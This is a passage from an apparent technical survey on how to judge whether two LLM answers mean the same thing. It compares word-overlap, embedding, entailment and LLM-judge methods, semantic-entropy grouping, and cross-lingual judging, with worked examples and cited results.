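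Even ordinary factual words can cover different things in different languages. German "Schnecke" covers both snails and slugs. If a model answers "slug" in English and "Schnecke" in German when asked what is eating the lettuce, the German answer is less specific but might refer to the same animal. Whether the two answers count as the same depends on whether the difference between snails and slugs matters for the question.

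A tester can often replace one broad comparison of two free-text answers with several narrow ones. With medical advice, for example, the tester can check separately whether both answers tell the patient to see a doctor, name the same medicine and give the same dose. Each of these is easier to check than whether the answers mean the same overall. A person still has to judge the remaining differences in tone and emphasis, and reasonable people may disagree about them.

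## Automatic tests of sameness of meaning

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a test that collects ten free-text answers to each one produces 36,765 pairs to compare. Few research teams can have people read that many, so most use a program as the consistency function. Five kinds are common, and two invented pairs of answers to "Is the medicine safe during pregnancy?" will show how they differ.

| Pair | One answer | The other answer | Right verdict |
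|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | The medicine is safe during pregnancy. | The medicine is not safe during pregnancy. | Different |
| Reworded | The medicine is safe during pregnancy. | Yes, pregnant women can take it safely. | Same |

### Five kinds of tool

#### Word overlap

ROUGE is a family of measures that researchers devised for scoring summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts the words that two texts share. If answers $a$ and $b$ have $|a|$ and $|b|$ words and share $m$ of them, the usual score is

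$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{|a| + |b|}$$

The negated pair shares six words, so it scores $12/13 = 0.92$. The reworded pair shares none and scores 0. Any cut-off that accepts the reworded pair also accepts the negated one. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, and it gives each pair the same score as before.

#### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text. Texts with similar content get similar lists, and a program compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A sentence encoder produces one embedding for a whole answer. BERTScore instead gives every word its own embedding, which depends on the words around it, and pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other answer:

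$$R = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad \text{BERTScore} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

This helps with the reworded pair, because "pregnancy" and "pregnant" have similar embeddings. But in the negated pair, every word except "not" has a nearly identical partner, so the score will be very high. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) used a sentence encoder to measure this problem. They paired correct answers with versions that differed only in the key fact, such as "Madrid" for "Paris". The average similarity over 1,000 of these contradictory pairs was 0.91.

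#### Paraphrase classifiers

A paraphrase classifier is a language model that reads both answers together and estimates the probability that they mean the same. Researchers train it on labelled sentence pairs, and the tester chooses a cut-off probability. Raj and colleagues trained theirs on PAWS, where counting shared words doesn't work. That should help with the negated pair, but many PAWS pairs differ by word order, as the two river sentences do. A model that has learned to detect swapped names may still miss "not". The reworded pair may also be difficult because it puts a full sentence next to a reply that starts with "Yes", and PAWS pairs don't look like that.

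#### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and gives probabilities for three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. To test for mutual entailment, the program runs the model twice, with each answer as the premise once. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) combines the two results with a geometric mean:

$$f(a, b) = \sqrt{P(a \Rightarrow b) \times P(b \Rightarrow a)}$$

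If the model gives 0.98 for "March 1987" entailing "1987" and 0.05 for the reverse, the geometric mean is 0.22 and the ordinary average is 0.52. The geometric mean therefore comes closer to requiring entailment in both directions.

A good entailment model should label the negated pair a contradiction in both directions and give it a score near 0. The reworded pair is harder because it's unclear what "it" refers to without the question. Testers can attach the question to each answer, but differences in length can still cause errors. When Hoche and colleagues paired short correct answers with much longer ones, such as "It is Paris." with "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", entailment models gave an average score of only 0.29. The average was 0.27 for pairs of a full sentence and a bare name.

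#### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the question, both answers and a written instruction, then gives a verdict. A capable judge should get both invented pairs right. It can also follow a special standard, such as "ignore differences in the level of detail", without new training.

A test of how any of these tools handles negation should include a pair such as "not safe" and "unsafe", which mean the same thing. A tool that merely reacts to the word "not" will judge them different.

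The tools also differ in how much computation they need. For ten answers, an encoder runs ten times, and the program then compares the stored embeddings. An entailment model runs 90 times to test every pair in both directions. An LLM judge that gives one verdict per pair runs 45 times, but it is usually a much larger model.

### The 2022 comparison

Raj and colleagues compared most of these tools before LLM judges were common. They generated 8,956 paraphrases of the TruthfulQA questions, used their PAWS classifier to select the best six for each question, and removed by hand any whose meaning differed from the original, which left 3,962. Four open OPT models, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, answered these questions, and GPT-3 answered the paraphrases of a random sample of 100 questions.

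Three volunteers then labelled 903 pairs of answers, again from 100 questions, marking a pair consistent if they thought both answers meant the same thing. Their Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two raters, was 0.84, high enough for their labels to serve as a standard for testing the tools.

| Consistency function | Correlation with human labels (OPT-2.7B) | Consistency score of GPT-3 |
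|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.70 | 42.5 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | 92.3 |
| Paraphrase classifier | 0.52 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.32 | 30.4 |
| Overlap of names | 0.15 | 19.8 |

All the scores in the last column are for the same GPT-3 answers. Readers who saw only one score would form opposite opinions of the model depending on whether it was "92.3% consistent" or "30.4% consistent".

These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means the tool and the volunteers put the items in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Entailment had the highest correlation, and Raj and colleagues recommended it for further study along with paraphrase detection. The gap between 0.54 and 0.52 is too small to rank the other two.

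These correlations don't show which GPT-3 score is right. A tool that halved all its scores would keep the same ranking and correlation. We also don't know whether the volunteers would have found GPT-3 closer to 42.5% or 62.2% consistent, because the answers they labelled came from OPT-2.7B.

#### Why BERTScore is almost always high

BERTScore stayed between 85.6 and 92.3 for all five models, whether they always chose the most probable next word ("greedy") or chose at random among the more probable ones ("sampled"). The results for the smallest model show how little BERTScore varies.

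| OPT-125M | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 90.7 | 86.1 |
| Paraphrase classifier | 27.7 | 6.2 |
| Entailment | 26.1 | 5.2 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 12.0 | 0.2 |

With sampling, the model's answers hardly ever matched by the other measures, but their BERTScore was still 86.1. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other answer, and even a poor match has a fairly similar embedding. Two answers to the same question also usually share a topic and many common words. In practice, the scale therefore starts at around 85 instead of 0.

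If we treat the lowest score in the study, 85.6, as zero, GPT-3's 92.3 becomes $(92.3 - 85.6)/(100 - 85.6) = 47\%$. This correction is rough because some of the answers behind the 85.6 did agree, but it shows that the 92.3 is high largely because the scale gives high scores even to answers that disagree.

A compressed scale doesn't affect rankings, so BERTScore could reach a correlation of 0.54 with the human labels and still barely separate the models. It gave the smallest OPT model 90.7 and the largest 90.3, while the paraphrase classifier put the largest ten points ahead.

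### Newer comparisons with human labels

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, tested the tools on longer answers from newer models. They collected 3,000 answers to 600 questions, then had both people and the tools judge whether each answer matched a reference answer.

| Tool | Agreement with human decisions |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 28.6% |
| BERTScore | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 56.2% |
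| BEM | 82.3% |
| Entailment model | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% |
| Entailment model plus string search | 84.5% |

BEM is a classifier trained to recognise equivalent answers, which comes from the work of Bulian and colleagues. The last tool also checks whether the reference appears word for word in the answer. (The paper's abstract gives 89.9% as the accuracy of the last two tools, but its results table has the lower figures shown here.)

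The published scores imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers, so a program that always said "yes" would have agreed with them 73% of the time. ROUGE-L did so badly because it rejected nearly everything. If a model's answer has 30 words and the reference has one, the overlap score can't exceed $2/31 \approx 0.06$, even when the answer is right. BERTScore might have done better with another cut-off, but the small Llama judge had a more basic problem, because its verdicts had almost no correlation with the human ones.

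The entailment model matched GPT-4o at a fraction of the cost, but its task was easier than a consistency test because it checked only whether the answer entails the reference. Mutual entailment also requires the shorter text to entail the longer one. The low scores that Hoche and colleagues found for answers of unequal length suggest that the model would make more errors in that direction.

Direct tests on two or more model answers are rarer. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) compared the scores of two LLM judges with scores agreed on by two experts for 100 lists of five answers. Each score was based on how the answers in a list grouped in meaning. The judges' scores were identical to the experts' for 66% of the lists and within one point for 91%. The correlation was about 0.80 for both judges, although one had about ten times as many parameters as the other. Such a judge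 may be good enough for an average over many questions, but its score for a single question is much less certain.

Higher figures often come from easier comparisons. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), people agreed with an automatic equivalence check on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs of questions (not answers), depending on the benchmark. The check had already accepted the rewordings in these pairs, so the result shows that it rarely accepted a bad rewording, but not how many good ones it rejected.

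#### Training a tool for the purpose

Hoche and colleagues argue that the standard tools fail because they were trained for other tasks. Their own encoder reads the question together with each answer. To get training data without human labels, they sampled several answers per question from a language model and had a larger model mark each one correct or incorrect. Training then moved the embeddings of correct answers closer together and further from those of incorrect answers.

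They used this encoder in four existing methods that detect errors from disagreement between answers, and it improved the results in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best version gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one 76% of the time, compared with 68% for the strongest earlier method. This evidence is indirect because the tests measure how well disagreement predicts errors, not whether people would call two answers the same.

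The training data also depends on the assumption that all correct answers to a question are equivalent, which is false for "Name a country that borders Greece". It contains no pairs of incorrect answers, but Hoche and colleagues say the encoder still groups wrong answers that agree, as a consistency test requires.

### Sorting answers by mutual entailment

A test with two senses needs only a verdict on each pair. When a model answers the same question many times, researchers often sort the answers into groups instead. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe three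 steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are.

If group $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the answers, the simplest version of the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give a semantic entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. If seven answers are "Paris" and three are "Lyon", the entropy is 0.61. A high value suggests that the model may be making up its answer. The wording of the question stays the same, so semantic entropy measures the randomness behind the same-sense baseline. The grouping step works equally well for answers to paraphrases of the question.

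Errors in the grouping change the entropy. If the entailment model fails to match some of the longer "Paris" answers with the shorter ones and splits the seven into groups of four and three, the entropy rises from 0.61 to 1.09. The language model then looks much less certain, although its answers have not changed.

#### Why the order matters

The usual procedure is greedy, meaning it assigns each answer to a group in turn and doesn't reconsider. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, as *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) does. If the answer and that member entail each other, the answer joins the group. If it matches none, it starts a new group.

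True mutual entailment is transitive, so a perfect entailment model would produce the same groups regardless of the order in which answers are compared. Real models make mistakes, so the order can affect the groups. For example, a model might match "Paris" with "It's Paris", and "It's Paris" with "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", but fail to match the shortest answer with the longest.

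| Answer that comes first | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | {Paris, It's Paris} and {The capital city…} | 0.64 |
| It's Paris | All three together | 0 |
| The capital city of France is indeed Paris | {The capital city…, It's Paris} and {Paris} | 0.64 |

As with numbers within a margin, the result depends on which answer starts the group, and in two of the six possible orders the model appears completely certain.

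*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) avoids this by comparing all pairs and grouping any answers connected by a chain of matches. The order no longer matters, but one wrong match can merge two large groups. For example, if five answers are "Paris" and five are "Lyon", there are 25 pairs that should not match. If the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly matching each pair, the chance of at least one wrong match is $1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 40\%$. *HEDGE* (2025) also joins chains of matches, but adds a filter for contradictions. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which groups answers by the overall pattern of matches, so a single error has less effect.

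#### Groups compared with human groups

McCabe and colleagues tested several ways of grouping on questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each of 131 questions 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers then checked how often a program and the person agreed that two answers belonged together or apart. On questions where the answers had more than one meaning, this was the result:

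| Method | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, entailment model | 85% |
| Mutual entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 84% |
| Embeddings, best cut-off | 82% |
| Embeddings, loosest cut-off | 66% |

With a well-chosen cut-off, embeddings did almost as well as entailment. The best cut-offs for counting two answers as neighbours were similarities of about 0.93 to 0.95, and the loosest was 0.85. As with BERTScore, all the useful information lies in a narrow part of the scale, and a tester without human labels would have to guess where that part is.

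The small entailment model did as well here as the LLM judge, despite its poor results in the tests by Hoche and colleagues, possibly because the answers were more alike in form. McCabe and colleagues told models to reply in "a single brief but complete sentence" in their main question-answering experiments. A similar instruction could prevent many length errors in a consistency test.

### What a judge prompt asks

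An LLM judge applies the standard in its prompt, so two judges built on the same model can be different consistency functions. Farquhar and colleagues give the judge a question and two possible answers, ask whether the first semantically entails the second, and allow three replies: entailment, contradiction or neutral. To test for mutual entailment, the program has to run the prompt again with the answers swapped.

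Other prompts ask about equivalence directly. In *CorpusQA*, a benchmark of questions about large collections of documents, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the judge a problem and two answers, and ask whether the answers have identical values or the same meaning, even in different notation. The judge must explain its decision before it replies yes or no. They also tell it not to solve the problem. This matters for a consistency test because a judge that works out the right answer may start marking the answers for correctness, and might then reject two wrong answers that agree.

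#### Whether the judge sees the question

All of these prompts include the question, which a judge needs to compare answers such as "5" and "5 times". The question also helps the judge distinguish answers that disagree from answers that are about different things. In *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares how people and models answer questions about traffic scenes, the judge first decides whether two answers are about the same thing and can be checked for agreement. If so, it then decides whether they agree. A refusal fails at the first step, so it doesn't count as a contradiction.

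Many published prompts call one of the two answers the reference or "gold" answer. A tester who reuses these prompts to test consistency should change that wording, because it presents one answer as correct and the other as the one to be judged. Lu and colleagues use the neutral labels "Answer 1" and "Answer 2", which need no change.

#### Yes/no verdicts and ratings

Some judges give a rating instead of a verdict. McCabe and colleagues ask GPT-4o-mini to rate from 0 to 100 how consistent an answer is with a reference. They adapted the prompt from earlier work that counted ratings above 70 as correct. *Setoka* (2026) defines a scale from 0 to 1. An answer gets 1.0 if it is fully equivalent, including names, numbers, dates and units; 0.7 to 0.9 if it has minor formatting differences or harmless extra detail; and 0.3 to 0.6 if it lacks important details.

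A tester can apply several cut-offs to the same ratings. Suppose a judge rates five pairs 100, 85, 72, 68 and 20:

| Rule | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Count ratings above 90 | 20% |
| Count ratings above 70 | 60% |
| Count ratings above 60 | 80% |
| Average the ratings | 69% |

At the usual cut-off of 70, one verdict in five depends on whether the judge gives a rating of 72 or 68, although it might easily swap the two on a second run. A cut-off of 70 can also mean different things under different prompts. On the *Setoka* scale it falls between missing details and harmless additions, but if a prompt doesn't describe its numbers, their meaning depends on the judge. A yes/no question avoids the cut-off, but its strictness also depends on the judge unless the prompt specifies which differences to ignore.

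#### The size of the judge

Saparina and Lapata compared two versions of Qwen3 as judges, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. Across several sets of answers, the judges' accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. The smaller judge was usually stricter and tended to reject correct answers with less obvious wording. Saparina and Lapata chose the smaller judge for their experiments because it was faster and cheaper.

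The 1.4% comes from a preliminary test in which the judges compared answers with references. The two judges may also disagree on more than 1.4% of individual answers, since errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A strict judge is a particular concern when measuring consistency, because it may reject the less obvious rewordings that the test needs to recognise. A small judge isn't always reliable either, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge failed in Balamurali and Cheng's test. A tester should check the chosen model and prompt together against a sample of human labels.

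### Extracting the answer before comparing

Shortening the answers is often easier than finding a better judge. In one of Balamurali and Cheng's examples, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The reference is "yes", but the model replies that one is an American director, the other was an American filmmaker, and both have the same nationality, without using the word "yes". If a program first reduces the reply to "yes", a label map can match it to the reference.

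The simplest way to extract a model's final answer is to have the model put it in a fixed place. Lu and colleagues require a last line that begins "The answer is:" and specify the format, such as two decimal places for numbers. A program can then copy the answer without interpreting the explanation before it. The extracted answers usually still vary somewhat. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ask for a final answer of a few words between two tags, then use an LLM judge to match variants such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

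They used this method to measure how often a small forecasting model repeats its answers. The model answered each of 296 questions ten times, and the researchers calculated the share of answers in the largest group. As they raised the temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6, this share fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37%. Because they compared only the short final answers, differences in the model's reasoning or style can't explain the fall.

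#### Extracting a stance

Questions about values rarely have a short final answer, but replies usually take a position that can be compared. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared models' answers to questions on topics such as euthanasia across paraphrases, translations and answer formats. To compare open-ended replies with multiple-choice answers, they had to reduce each reply to the stance it expressed. They found the models relatively consistent overall, but less so on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones.

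Suppose a model twice supports legal euthanasia, once because people should control their own lives and once because it can end suffering. Neither argument entails the other, so an entailment model would probably classify the answers as different. A stance classifier labels both "support" and counts them as the same. That is the right result if the test is meant to measure which side the model takes, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model gives the same reasons each time.

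The set of labels also affects the score. If the only labels are "support" and "oppose", the classifier must assign a balanced reply to one of them, so a small change in emphasis between two balanced replies can count as a complete reversal. Adding a "neutral" label prevents this, but then a model that answers every question with "there are good arguments on both sides" is scored as perfectly consistent without taking a position.

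Extraction also discards whatever the labels don't cover. "Yes, with strict safeguards" and "Yes, for any adult who asks" both become "support", although they recommend different laws. If such conditions matter, the tester can extract them as separate labels, as with the details of medical advice.

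## Comparing answers written in different languages

A label map can match "yes" with "ja", and a list of accepted names can match "Berlin" with "Berlino", but neither works for whole sentences. Suppose we ask a model in English and in German when a pharmacy opens, and it gives these answers:

- "The pharmacy opens at half past seven on weekdays."
- "Die Apotheke öffnet werktags um halb acht."

"Halb acht" means halfway to eight, so the German and English answers both give 7:30. "Werktags" is a common translation of "on weekdays", but in German law and on many timetables it includes Saturday. The answers are therefore the same if the question is only about the time, but they may not be for someone who wants to go on a Saturday.

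A program can compare the answers by four routes:

| Route | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Translate into one language | The English answer and an English translation of the German one |
| Use a multilingual embedding or entailment model | The two original sentences |
| Use a multilingual LLM judge | The two original sentences, together with the question |
| Fix the answer language | Two English answers, because the German prompt ends with "Answer in English" |

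### Translating the answers

The tester machine-translates all the answers into a common language, usually English, then compares them with an entailment model, an LLM judge or another tool that works in one language. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026), which studies how to make models forget facts in several languages, translates both the model's answer and the reference into English and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether they mean the same thing. This is meant to avoid ambiguity in judging low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. But the translator also has to handle those languages, so this partly moves the problem from the judge to the translator.

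A fluent translation of the German answer, "The pharmacy opens at half past seven on weekdays," is identical to the English answer, so even exact match returns 1. If the German answer includes Saturday, the translation has removed the difference, and no judge can recover it from the English text.

A literal translation can make matching answers seem different. Suppose an English answer gives a pharmacy's opening time as 7:30 and a German answer gives it as "halb acht", which also means 7:30. Translated literally, the German becomes "half eight", which means 8:30 to a British reader, so the answers seem to be an hour apart. A literal translation could also hide a real disagreement. If the English answer had been "half eight", the two would match despite giving different times. Large numbers carry a similar risk, because a German "Billion" is an English trillion.

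Translation can alter even very short answers. *MKA* (2025) describes a method that lets a model decline to answer when its answers in several languages disagree. The questions are multiple-choice, but the researchers couldn't use exact match to mark the final answers because translation often changed the wording of the options.

Rating translations before comparing the answers can catch bad ones. *XHotpotQA* (2026) has an LLM judge rate translations of short answers from 0 to 100. A translation scores at most 20 if it turns a yes into a no or states a different fact, and at most 40 if it adds unsupported content. "Half eight" for "halb acht" should fail such a check, but "on weekdays" for "werktags" would probably pass because it is the usual translation.

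A control can show how much translation affects the verdicts. The tester takes pairs of German answers to the same German question, compares them in German, and compares them again after translating both into English. If many verdicts change, either the translator is altering the answers or the judge is less accurate in one of the languages. The model under test can't be the cause, because both comparisons start from the same answers.

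The judge can also see the original answers alongside the translations. In *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025) take a similar approach to judging answer quality. They use translations to draw up a checklist, then give the final judge the untranslated texts to avoid translation bias.

### Multilingual embeddings and entailment models

A multilingual encoder gives similar embeddings to sentences that mean the same in different languages. Researchers commonly build one by starting with an encoder that works well in English. They then train a second encoder on English sentences and their translations, so that it gives both versions nearly the same embedding as the first encoder gives the English sentence. With a multilingual encoder, the program can calculate the cosine similarity of the two pharmacy answers without translating either.

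Their similarity will probably be high, and it will probably stay high if the German answer says "halb neun" (8:30) instead, because the rest of the sentence is the same. One-language encoders have this weakness too, as the near-identical scores for "Paris" and "Madrid" showed. Training on translations may add another problem. If translators usually render "werktags" as "on weekdays", the encoder learns to treat the two as equivalent, so the possible difference about Saturday is lost here too.

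*Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) tests encoders on French and German sentences. A language model writes "tricky" alternatives to a sentence's true translation, with similar words and structure but a different meaning. The encoder passes if it places the true translation closest to the original. Ranking the true translation first is easier than passing a consistency test, which needs one cut-off that separates matching from non-matching answers across all questions.

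*MKA* uses a similarity cut-off of 0.85 with one of the encoders from that test. The same cut-off may not suit every pair of languages. If an encoder was trained on few Yoruba translations, it may give even correct ones lower similarity scores, and a fixed cut-off would then make a model look less consistent in Yoruba than in German.

A multilingual entailment model is better suited to the pharmacy example because it can test entailment in each direction separately. If "werktags" includes Saturday, the German answer entails the English one, but not the other way round. The model can detect this only if it has learned that meaning of "werktags". Training examples also often have both sentences in the same language, so it may have been trained on few mixed-language pairs.

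### Showing both originals to a judge

An LLM judge can read the question and both answers as written. For the pharmacy pair, its prompt can require the time to match, but not the days.

*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), which tests research agents on evidence in other languages, includes a prompt that could be adapted for this purpose. The judge extracts the final answer from a response, then decides whether it refers to the same entity, concept or value as the correct answer, whatever the language. The prompt includes examples such as "서울" and "Seoul". The judge must not solve the problem itself, and must answer "no" if there is any ambiguity. Under this strict rule, the pharmacy pair might fail because of "werktags", unless the prompt specifies that only the time counts.

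*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* measures consistency this way. The researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand, but they describe this check only for verdicts on whether an answer was correct. The check doesn't show how often the judge was right about whether two answers agreed.

### Fixing the answer language

Adding "Answer in English" to the German prompt removes the need for a cross-language comparison, but the test no longer measures the answers that a German-speaking user would normally get. If the model always writes "halb acht" (7:30) for 8:30 in its German answers, comparing two English answers won't reveal the error.

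The instruction may also change which facts the model can recall. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, one strategy has the model translate each question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. On questions about general facts, this was much more accurate than answering directly:

| | Average of 13 languages | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.8% | 39.3% |
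| Reasoning in the question's language | 61.3% | 52.6% |
| Going through English | 66.8% | 67.2% |

Some of the improvement came from reasoning before answering, but going through English helped further, especially in Japanese. The strategies that used other languages also raised consistency by more than the gains in accuracy could explain. To test this, the researchers measured how consistent pairs of direct answers were when both were right, when only one was right and when both were wrong. They then calculated the consistency expected if only the shares of these three cases had changed. Exploring all the test's languages and combining the results gave a consistency score six points higher than expected.

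These models did more than write their final answer in English, so a simple "Answer in English" instruction may have a smaller effect. It would probably still make a model look more consistent than its users find it.

The instruction to answer in English is more useful as a second condition. A tester can ask the model each German question twice, once requesting an answer in German and once in English. If the English answers match the model's answers to the same questions in English but the German answers don't, the model probably understands the German questions, and the problem is more likely to be in producing the German answers.

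It is often better to avoid translation by asking for answers in a language-neutral format. For example, a German prompt can ask for the opening time as four digits, such as "0730". For cultural questions in eight languages, *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) asks for a short phrase instead of offering answer options, and compares the phrases by rules, without embeddings or LLM judges. Removing the options lowered chance agreement from about 0.25 to below 0.01, so hardly any of the remaining agreement was accidental.

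Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, avoid comparing answers across languages because they think such judgements may be less reliable. Instead, an LLM judge marks each answer against a reference in the same language, and the researchers compare the percentages of correct answers. This works for their purpose of finding out whether the language of a question affects which source a model uses, but comparing marks can't show whether two wrong answers agree.

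### How reliable are multilingual judges?

Most studies of multilingual judges test whether the judges can recognise a correct or good answer, not whether they can tell if two answers match. So the results aren't error rates for a consistency function, but they do show whether a judge treats the same content the same way across languages, which a judge that compares answers must also do.

#### The same answer in 23 languages

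*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested three judges on 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. The judges saw each question with its correct answer and, separately, with an incorrect one, and had to accept or reject the answer. Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. It cost about a thirtieth as much as GPT-6.1 on this test.

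| Judge | Same verdict as in English (average of 22 languages) | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in German | Accuracy in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.1% | 93.1% |
| Jev | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 68.8% |

All three judges were nearly as accurate in German as in English. The benchmark classes both Yoruba and Albanian as low-resource, but Jev gave the same verdict as in English 77.5% of the time in Yoruba and 96.8% in Albanian, so a tester can't rely on that label to predict how well a judge will do.

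10.5% of Jev's verdicts were right in English but wrong in the low-resource languages, while only 1.4% changed from wrong to right. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted an incorrect answer. Qwen more often rejected correct answers. If the judges made similar errors when deciding whether two answers match, Jev would make a model look more consistent in Yoruba than it is, and Qwen would make it look less consistent.

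Translating the judge's instructions didn't help. Jev's accuracy on the non-English questions was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with instructions in the language of the question.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested judges on identical content in 23 languages and also found them more lenient in lower-resource languages. The judges picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time. But with a single cut-off score for accepting answers, acceptance rates differed by up to 43% between languages. If a judge adds a few points to every Yoruba answer, the better one still scores higher, but more answers pass the cut-off. The same could happen with graded ratings of how well two answers match. Other studies have found lower scores for low-resource languages, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the judge and the task.

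#### Why an earlier study found much less agreement

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judges on five tasks in 25 languages. Agreement between verdicts in different languages was low, with an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3. In the newer study by Liu and colleagues, agreement was 0.95 for GPT-6.1, 0.81 for Jev and 0.63 for Qwen.

The judges in the older study were weaker, but its design also lowered kappa. Every answer they judged was the reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct". A few errors can then bring kappa close to zero, as with a model that nearly always outputs "yes".

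We can reverse the kappa formula to estimate how often the verdicts in two languages matched. On the question-answering task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. Chance agreement was therefore $0.9767^2 + 0.0233^2 \approx 0.954$, and the observed agreement was about

$$0.954 + 0.14 \times (1 - 0.954) \approx 0.96$$

GPT-4o accepted 92.04% and had a kappa of 0.37, so the same calculation gives about 0.91. Its verdicts matched less often despite its higher kappa. A test with only correct answers also can't detect false acceptances, the error that Jev made most in low-resource languages.

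#### Answers in two languages at once

A matching judge must read two languages at once. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges on a similar task. For each question, the judge chose between an English answer and one in another language, only one of which was correct. The researchers compared each judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English and when it was in the other language.

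When the question was in English, the judges usually favoured English answers. When it was in the other language, the results varied more. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the other language. Unfamiliar wording explained only part of the bias.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found no general preference for English. Four judges compared pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Their preferences changed in 10.7 to 14.4% of cases when the language changed from English. But when the two answers were translations of each other, most verdicts were ties, and the others more often favoured the Chinese answer. Zhou and colleagues' judges had to choose a winner, which may be one reason the results differ. Deciding whether two answers match doesn't require a winner, so a preference for one language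 may do less harm there.

#### Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in three related languages, using the same settings. GPT-5-mini then rated the dialogues. Chung and Freienthal argue that if GPT-5-mini applied the same standards in each language, it should rank the models in about the same order.

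The models ranked similarly in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian for grammar, readability and fluency. For coherence, the reported correlation was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. These figures are hard to reconcile with the same paper's average coherence scores, which put the models in almost the same order in all three languages. At most one pair of models changes places between any two languages, which would give correlations of about 0.8 or higher.

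Human ratings were available only for Estonian, and Chung and Freienthal can't rule out that the dialogues themselves differed in coherence. So the study is weak evidence that judges apply different standards of coherence in different languages.

#### Making judges agree more

Training a judge in several languages can improve its ratings in the languages where it is weaker. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a judge with 8 billion parameters to rate answers from 1 to 5. When the judge was trained only in English, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the reference ratings in English and 0.59 in Basque. Multilingual training raised the Basque correlation to 0.76 but lowered the English one to 0.80.

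Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, improve agreement without training. The judge model translates an item into several languages and judges each version separately. If the verdicts differ, it is given all of them with their reasons and judges again, for up to three rounds. On Wino-X, a commonsense task, this raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 67.0% to 72.9% and its kappa from 0.22 to 0.39. A majority vote across the languages was only 50.4% accurate, so most of the benefit must have come from reconsidering the reasons.

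A consistency test could have the judge compare the original answers, then compare them again with both in English, and a third time with both in German. A bilingual person would only need to check the pairs on which the verdicts differ, though this wouldn't catch an error that the judge makes in all three comparisons.

### Are there direct tests?

A direct test would need pairs of model answers in different languages, with human verdicts on whether each pair matches. Such a collection is hard to find. The closest alternatives use other kinds of text:

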